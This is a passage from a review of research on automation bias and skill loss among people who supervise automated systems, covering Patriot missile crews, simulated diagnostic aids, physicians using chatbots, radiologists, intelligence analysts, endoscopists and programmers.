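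The comparison also cannot show that Navy training produces fewer errors, because error rates cannot be calculated from a handful of accidents without knowing how many tracks each service's crews judged and under what conditions. Kahn and colleagues left time pressure, workload, stress and task difficulty outside the scope of their study, and these could account for much of the difference. In 2003 Patriot's assigned job was stopping ballistic missiles, which leaves little time for discussion, and the battery that hit the Tornado was largely cut off. A cruiser has more people to examine a track, though the Vincennes also had them and still shot down an airliner.

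The two designs also differ in that an Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence it. The standby arrangement before the second shoot-down was meant to add such a point, but it failed because the order that prepared the launchers also released them to fire. Better training could have taught the director that the order did both, but a separate firing command would have removed the problem.

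### What the Army changed

The first remedy was to restrict firing rather than change the training. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the invasion, so there were no more mistaken launches. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the restriction would have been dangerous if Iraq had fired more of them. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

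Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The researchers recommended giving operators real control over engagements and reconsidering how much expertise the job required. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Defense Science Board wanted training to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

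The Army did accept that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added more checks to the chain of command and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Trainees now learn how to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts a classification. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had known how to do this and had received an answer within the minute.

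But the Army mostly added new material to old courses without making the training much longer. Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, which is enough when things work as they should, from adaptive expertise, which operators need when the automation fails or something happens that no drill covers. Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise and takes longer to acquire. Patriot operators often moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient, whereas airline pilots have to keep training and passing tests throughout their careers.

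Later tests suggest that the changes were not enough. In *Patriot*, its assessment for the 2013 financial year, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". It had found the same in tests of two earlier software versions. Before the latest test, the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. The result may understate the competence of crews in the field, but it also shows how quickly a unit can lose competence when the Army treats its operators as interchangeable.

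In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. By then he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise such a system, because humans are bad at staying vigilant when almost nothing goes wrong. He still wanted longer training built around difficult cases. Staff turnover and software changes also affect the results when whole units are tested, so measuring how much difficult cases help requires experiments in which only some trainees see a machine fail.

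## Trainees shown a machine's failures, and physicians given wrong advice

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared trainees who saw a machine fail with trainees who were only told that it might. Those who saw it fail became better at catching that kind of failure, but not a different kind. More recent trials have tested physicians, radiologists and intelligence analysts, and the results depend heavily on what the training contained and what the researchers compared it with.

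### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

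The students spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand. On a second day they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then failed to report two of the ten practice faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

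| Error in the test | Students who met missed alarms in training | Students who only heard that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed (omission error) | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed (omission error) | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis (commission error) | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the other students. This helped them notice a fault when there was no alarm, but it did not improve how they handled the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings that could have confirmed or contradicted what the aid told them, and about three-quarters of all the students made the wrong repair.

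In another experiment with 24 people, researchers in the same laboratory reversed the failures, so that the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. They apparently learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but went on trusting its alarms. A caseworker who practises on files that a benefits system failed to flag may likewise read unflagged files more carefully afterwards without questioning the system's refusals any more than before.

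The groups were very small (the 18% in the table is two people out of eleven), so the true size of the effect is uncertain. However, a gap as large as the one at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap had almost closed by the second missed fault. By then the untrained students had experienced a failure during the test, and it seems to have taught them about as much as the training had taught the others. The advantage of training was that students experienced their first failure during practice. That matters a great deal for a Patriot crew, whose first failure can kill someone. A mistake in a benefits office usually does less damage, but the staff may never hear about it, and then they cannot learn from it.

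### Reducing the bias without preventing it

Dietrich Manzey, who worked on both Berlin experiments, also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In his own data, training sharply reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm, but two of the eleven trained students still overlooked it.

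Every student was warned and told to cross-check, but 80% of those who received nothing more overlooked the first fault the system missed. The review also found that "simple practice" cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system. This makes sense, because someone who practises with a machine that always works mostly learns that checking it wastes effort.

Two years after the review, Manzey's laboratory produced better evidence that seeing the aid fail reduces the bias. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 students in a similar simulation. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session, then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before making another mistake. Of these 44 students, 2 (4.5%) followed the second wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had not seen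 the aid fail before, 9 (20%) followed its wrong diagnosis.

The students who had seen an early failure trusted the aid less at first. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but they continued to check it, looking at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% in the other group. In Skitka's flight experiment for NASA, the students had distrusted their aid but had not checked it. How much operators say they trust a machine is therefore a poor guide to whether they check it, and a poor measure of whether a training course has worked.

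Training still did not fully prevent these errors, partly because some people check readings without taking them in. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, 4 of these 5 answered incorrectly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing".

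It was even more common in another experiment from the same paper, where 18 of 42 students with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading once the figures stopped matching the diagnosis, while the rest kept their usual pace.

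Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish operators who never look at contrary evidence from those who look and still defer to the machine. Among the Berlin students there was a third group, who looked at the evidence but did not notice that it contradicted the machine. This group makes it harder for a deployer to audit its staff, because a log can record that a caseworker opened the payslips but not that the caseworker read them. For the same reason, requiring everyone to open the payslips could lead to few corrections.

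It is uncertain how much experiencing failures in training reduces the bias outside the laboratory. The students in the 2012 experiment received the second wrong diagnosis at most about two hours after the first, whereas an operator may work with a system for years between serious failures, a limit that Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. The symptoms in the experiment also flatly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, which is often not true in real cases.

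### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

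Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT for each. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

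Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of correct final diagnoses fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same good advice, so they probably understate the effect of the errors in the other three. If both groups did equally well where the advice was good, the second group must have scored about 62% on the cases with errors. That is a serious drop from 85%, but physicians still often reached a sound answer despite the chatbot's errors, though some of them had not consulted it.

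The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it does not measure what the training achieved, because both groups had taken the course. Sánchez (2026) makes this point about the missing comparison group in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. A score of 60% by untrained physicians on the altered cases would suggest that the course was useless, while a score of 30% would suggest that it had halved the drop in scores caused by the wrong advice.

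The 14 points also combine two effects. A wrong recommendation could mislead physicians, and it also left them without the correct one that helped their colleagues. The trial had no third group working without a chatbot, so it cannot separate these effects. It therefore cannot show that a chatbot that is wrong half the time leaves physicians worse off than no chatbot.

An earlier trial from the same research programme, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did compare physicians with and without a chatbot. All participants had completed training. The trial's registration, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), required at least 10 hours of it. Of the 58 physicians who finished the trial, those with access to the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference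 was 27.5 points. The two groups took about the same time per case.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial that gave half of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 but did not test training. The physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Pakistani physicians gained more, perhaps because they knew how to use a chatbot, but comparing the two trials doesn't establish that.

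The comparison cannot support that conclusion. With conventional resources alone, the American physicians scored 74% and the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6%, so a chatbot had much more room to help in Pakistan. The trials also took place in different health systems. A fair test would give the same cases to trained and untrained physicians from the same hospitals, which neither trial did.

Trained physicians also missed good advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. They must sometimes have failed to ask it for the right answer or rejected the right answer when they got it. A course that only taught them to be more sceptical might have reduced the errors caused by wrong advice but led them to miss even more good advice.

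The trials also presented wrong advice far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Serious errors in half the recommendations give a physician more reason to become careful during the session than a single error after hundreds of sound ones. Current models also give wrong answers less often than the GPT-4o used in these trials. The effect in daily practice could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points.

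### How far experience protected radiologists

Years of practice might protect physicians from wrong advice better than a short course does. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

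Sánchez reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when given a correct suggestion and 45.5% when given a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The table shows the two quantities that determine sensitivity, calculated from these results.

| Radiologists' experience | Departed from a correct suggestion | Gave the right rating despite a wrong suggestion | Implied sensitivity (d′), at least |
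|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderate | 18.7% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

Inexperienced radiologists departed from correct suggestions as often as they corrected wrong ones. Judging by these figures, they could not tell the two apart. Very experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones did, but departed from correct suggestions slightly less often, so their advantage came from better judgment rather than greater suspicion.

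The sensitivity figures are minimums because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong rating, and the calculation counts that as a failure to correct it. The figures are also rough because they come from group averages. The researchers could not assign experience at random, so the senior radiologists may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern agrees with what Benk and Miller found with word puzzles.

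Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were wrong unusually often and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so this is not an error rate to expect in a clinic. But the result shows that even senior professionals need training in how the machine fails.

Experience with images may also help less when the machine gives no alert. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The Berlin students learned to avoid such omission errors by practising with missed alarms, but nobody has tried that training on the readers.

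Some of this deference has little to do with computers. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or, as they believed, from a human expert. A hospital might therefore do better to teach staff how to weigh any second opinion than to teach them about AI in particular, although the experiment tested neither kind of training.

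### Warning labels and traffic lights

A deployer could also put a reminder on the screen instead of running the course. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other possible diagnosis was correct, and could then change their answer. Half the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

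Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title slightly overstates this result, because the confidence interval includes considerable effects in either direction, from less than half the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than two and a half times the odds. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people typically give advice in similar experiments, so there was little excessive trust for a warning to reduce.

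This experiment could not have detected an improvement in judgment. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately gave each case signs of both diagnoses, so changing an answer was neither right nor wrong. The results measure willingness to follow advice. Even a warning that worked perfectly on this measure would only have made students more suspicious, since it contains no information about which recommendations are mistaken.

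Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a reminder that does contain such information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to the Pakistani trial of wrong advice, they gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a score and a coloured light for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

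Three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The physicians therefore learned which recommendations deserved a second look, which a general course cannot teach them.

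The physicians' own sensitivity may not have improved at all. A second machine warned them about the first, and they would presumably lose the benefit without it. The method also depends on the other models recognising the error. They may spot mistakes that researchers insert deliberately more easily than mistakes that a model makes by itself, because models trained on similar material can miss the same errors. A green light on a shared mistake could mislead a physician more than no light. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so it cannot show whether the accuracy figure contributed anything.

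Everyone in this trial had completed at least 10 hours of training, so the results show that training had left room for improvement. If the lights work equally well for untrained staff, a deployer with a limited budget could spend less on the course.

### Analysts who learned to recognise AI-made images

The most direct evidence that training can improve judgment itself comes from a study of intelligence analysts. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) studied 32 analysts employed by the US government. Each analyst judged whether 40 pictures were real photographs or AI-made, took a 30-minute class and then judged 40 new ones.

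The teacher showed 50 AI-made images and 7 real ones, pointing out signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and objects that could not work. The real images also had flaws, such as marks left by file compression, so analysts could see that a flaw does not prove that AI made the image.

Similar courses had often made people suspicious of everything. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training improved the detection of AI-made faces by nearly 20 percentage points but reduced accuracy on real faces by 5. Such training improves overall accuracy when fakes and real faces are equally common, but reduces it when errors are rare. In the earlier benefits example, the same changes would correct 10 more wrong decisions but wrongly change 47.5 more correct ones.

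Kamali and colleagues report that their class raised accuracy by 9 points, mostly because analysts got better at recognizing real photographs, but that figure needs correcting. Half the analysts saw picture set A before the class and set B after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. Their statistical model estimates the effect of the class from the difference between the two groups' gains, even though both groups attended. The table shows the accuracy that their estimates imply for each group.

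| Order of the pictures | Before the class | After the class | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% | 1 point |
| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

This is the pattern to expect if the class helped everyone somewhat and set A happened to be easier. The average of the two gains, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate of the improvement. By the same method, accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-made images and 3 on real ones, so the analysts mostly got better at catching fakes.

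The main conclusion still holds, because the researchers averaged across both orders when they calculated sensitivity. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 on the d′ scale, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts caught more fakes without rejecting more real photographs. They became slightly more willing to call a picture AI-made, but this shift was small enough to be due to chance.

Analysts with no digital forensics experience improved by 9.2 points and those with more than a year of experience improved by 2.0, though each of these groups had only about ten people. The novices had started about 11 points behind, so a short class may be most useful for helping newcomers catch up with their colleagues.

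No comparison group judged the 80 pictures without attending the class, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40. The second test also followed immediately, so it didn't measure whether the gain lasted. The class took place in 2024, and image generators have improved so much since then that some of the signs it taught are probably now rare. An analyst who still relies on counting fingers might wrongly clear a newer fake. A caseworker who has learned the typical mistakes of one version of a benefits system would face the same problem after an update.

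### Which training raises sensitivity

The more successful courses showed trainees specific failures and gave them a way to recognise each one. The Berlin students experienced a missed alarm and learned to watch the readings between alarms, and the analysts learned what a wrong shadow looks like. According to Kamali and colleagues, Bray and colleagues found no significant improvement in an earlier experiment when people received only a written checklist of such signs, without example pictures or feedback.

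Of the trainees here, researchers measured sensitivity only in the analysts. In Berlin, Bahner and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues counted how many of the machine's errors students caught, but did not report how often students who had seen failures rejected correct diagnoses. These students probably did become better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because they looked at more of the relevant readings and the readings gave a clear answer. In a job with less conclusive evidence, the same habit of checking could also lead to more false alarms.

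Training in general AI literacy has the weakest support, although it is the easiest kind to buy. In the Pakistani trials, trained physicians did well with good advice and worse with bad advice, as untrained physicians presumably would too. The 20 hours of instruction may well have helped them write better questions, which is useful but is not oversight. The trials cannot show whether it improved their judgment, made them more suspicious or did neither.

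The experienced radiologists had far more than 20 hours of preparation and still followed many wrong suggestions. But their experience was in reading mammograms, and they had no practice with the supposed system's errors, so their mistakes don't show that training hardly works. The first ten suggestions had also led them to believe the system was reliable. A radiologist who had seen it fail in training might have done better, as the Berlin students did. The experiment did not test this, but it suggests that operators need both subject knowledge and practice with failures, and that a deployer should not expect one to replace the other.

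A hospital could settle much of the dispute by running a trial. It would randomly assign physicians to a general AI course, practice on real mistakes by the hospital's system, or no training. It would then give all of them a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations, with errors about as rare as in daily work, and count both the good recommendations they rejected and the bad ones they accepted. The trial would be expensive because each physician would have to work through many cases to see even a few errors. The hospital should also repeat the test months later, since by then physicians may have forgotten the training or lost some of their own diagnostic skill by using the system every day.

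## Endoscopists who found fewer growths without AI after working with it

Skill loss, also called deskilling, is the main reason one course at the start of a job may not be enough. A deployer can reteach a forgotten lesson in an afternoon, but restoring skills built over years of practice takes longer.

The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where experienced doctors began using AI on some days and then found growths in fewer of the patients they examined without it. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. The idea that relying on automation can weaken people's skills is much older than these systems.

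### Bainbridge's argument

Writing mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. But doing the routine tasks also kept the operator skilled. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. When the operator has to take over, the process is also probably behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

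Bainbridge thought the same was true of knowledge. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She therefore expected trainees taught in a classroom without practical exercises to understand little and soon forget most of what they did understand.

Watching the machine does not replace this practice. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, some of the Berlin students opened the readings that contradicted the aid and then misremembered them.

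The problem may stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never acquire. A benefits office could face the same problem when people who have only reviewed the software's answers replace retiring caseworkers who once assessed claims themselves.

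She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Yet deployers are inclined to cut training as the software improves.

Bainbridge argued that operators' skills would decline, but she offered few measurements. The studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow the same people as their skills declined. Experiments are needed to show how fast a skill declines and whether judgment declines in the same way as manual control.

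### What happened in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

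Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the AI was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

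The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) barely changed when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

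The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about as often as before. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, but they suggest the doctors were mostly missing less dangerous growths.

The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The two clinics with the highest starting rates also declined most, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would help explain why those two clinics declined most, but it explains less well why all four declined.

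### Whether the doctors lost a skill

The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients in the second period included more men, who have adenomas more often, but they were also slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62), and younger people have adenomas less often. The analysis adjusted for both sex and age, although it only divided patients into under 60 and 60 or over. The clinics had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations.

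The doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These counts exclude screening examinations, so the increase does not show that the doctors were working faster. But patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

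Another reason for caution is that even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues think such trials may exaggerate the benefit, because their comparison groups include doctors whom AI has already made less attentive. It is also possible that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

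Budzyń and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that the two periods were short and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that the doctors were getting worse anyway, but it also makes it less likely that AI had eroded their skills. The doctors also still did nearly half of these colonoscopies without AI, so they had not stopped practising.

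A change in attention fits the timing better, since it could appear within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors still had the ability but were using less of it, and the lapse might also disappear quickly.

In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, which they called "skill reallocation". They suggested that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about each growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether the doctors improved at anything else, and better attention to other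 tasks would not have helped a patient whose adenoma was missed on a day without AI.

In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and his co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. Sánchez also calls the result a signal from a single study, which does not show that any loss is lasting.

### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication came out in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted polyps (growths of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across instead of adenomas of any size.

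| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | On AI-free days, while still using AI on others | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | After AI was removed | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 inexperienced | After AI was removed | 31.9% | 36.3% |

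Neither Norwegian group changed by more than chance could explain. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, occurring while doctors still use AI on other days and disappearing some time after they stop. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of ability.

However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a substantial decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 points, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI had not measurably helped these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much. It did help the inexperienced doctors, whose rate rose to 39.5% during that phase. But they were also gaining experience over the two years, which could hide some skill loss. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

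An earlier Japanese study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection rates in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. An effect that disappears once AI is gone cannot explain the difference from the Polish result, because the hospital used AI throughout. But the study covered a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

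The detection rate may also be the wrong measure to track. In the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI, according to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Patients were not assigned to rooms at random, so those in the AI-free rooms may have been sicker. Still, a hospital that tracked only the detection rate would not notice if doctors began finding more trivial growths and fewer serious ones.

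None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Together they give hospitals reason to check for skill loss, but they do not establish the effect or its size.

### Programmers who never acquired the skill

The Polish doctors had decades of experience before the AI arrived. New staff may never build up that experience, and the evidence for this concern is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chatbot beside the editor that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked.

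Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but both gaps are large. The AI group had finished the programming task only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

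The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the ability an operator needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So even experienced people can fail to learn a new tool properly if AI does the work for them.

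Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
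| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This table is a weak basis for designing a course, because nobody assigned participants to these patterns. People who ask about concepts may be better learners anyway, and the highest score comes from only two people. A trial that taught some programmers to ask for explanations and compared them with others could show whether asking improves scores.

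The programmers also took the quiz immediately after the task, so it is weak evidence of what they would have known months later. AI also does not always hinder learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more, and with less effort, than those who practised alone. But they did no better than people who had only seen an AI-written cover letter that they could not edit. A good example may be enough to teach someone to write a better letter, but it would not give them practice in finding out why a program fails.

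In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that handing thinking over to AI can keep people from acquiring skills and erode the ones they have, but that the risk depends on how they use AI.

### Which skills an operator has to keep

Operators do not need to keep every skill they had before automation. Shen and Tamkin consider three skills important for overseeing AI-written code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect remembering the exact syntax of a command to matter less, because a programmer can look it up. By the same reasoning, a caseworker must still be able to read a payslip, know which income counts under the benefit rules, and work out the right answer in an unusual case. It is probably acceptable for the caseworker to become slower at adding up a year's wages by hand.

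Endoscopists can leave less of the search to the AI, because it marks only the growths it detects and they have to keep searching the rest of the screen for the ones it misses. Doctors who rely on the AI instead can miss what it misses, as happened with radiologists who detected fewer cancers when the AI had missed them.

Whether an operator must also be able to do the whole job without the machine depends on what happens when the machine breaks down. Bainbridge thought that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap, but somebody or something has to keep an aircraft flying. A benefits office can often hold its files until the software works again, so its staff need sound judgment more than speed, while a Patriot crew under attack needs both.

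Beginners may still have to practise skills that experts can safely let lapse, because the programmers in the trial seem to have learned to find errors by writing code and getting it wrong. The trial did not test whether forgetting syntax is harmless, since the researchers left it out of the quiz and gave participants hints about it. Until somebody tests this, it would be sensible to have new caseworkers decide some claims themselves before they see the system's answer.

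For people already in the job, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they had AI-free days throughout, possibly because doctors usually don't find out when they overlook an adenoma, and practice without feedback teaches little. Practice on recorded examinations in which the growths are already known would provide that feedback without denying any patient AI for the sake of training.

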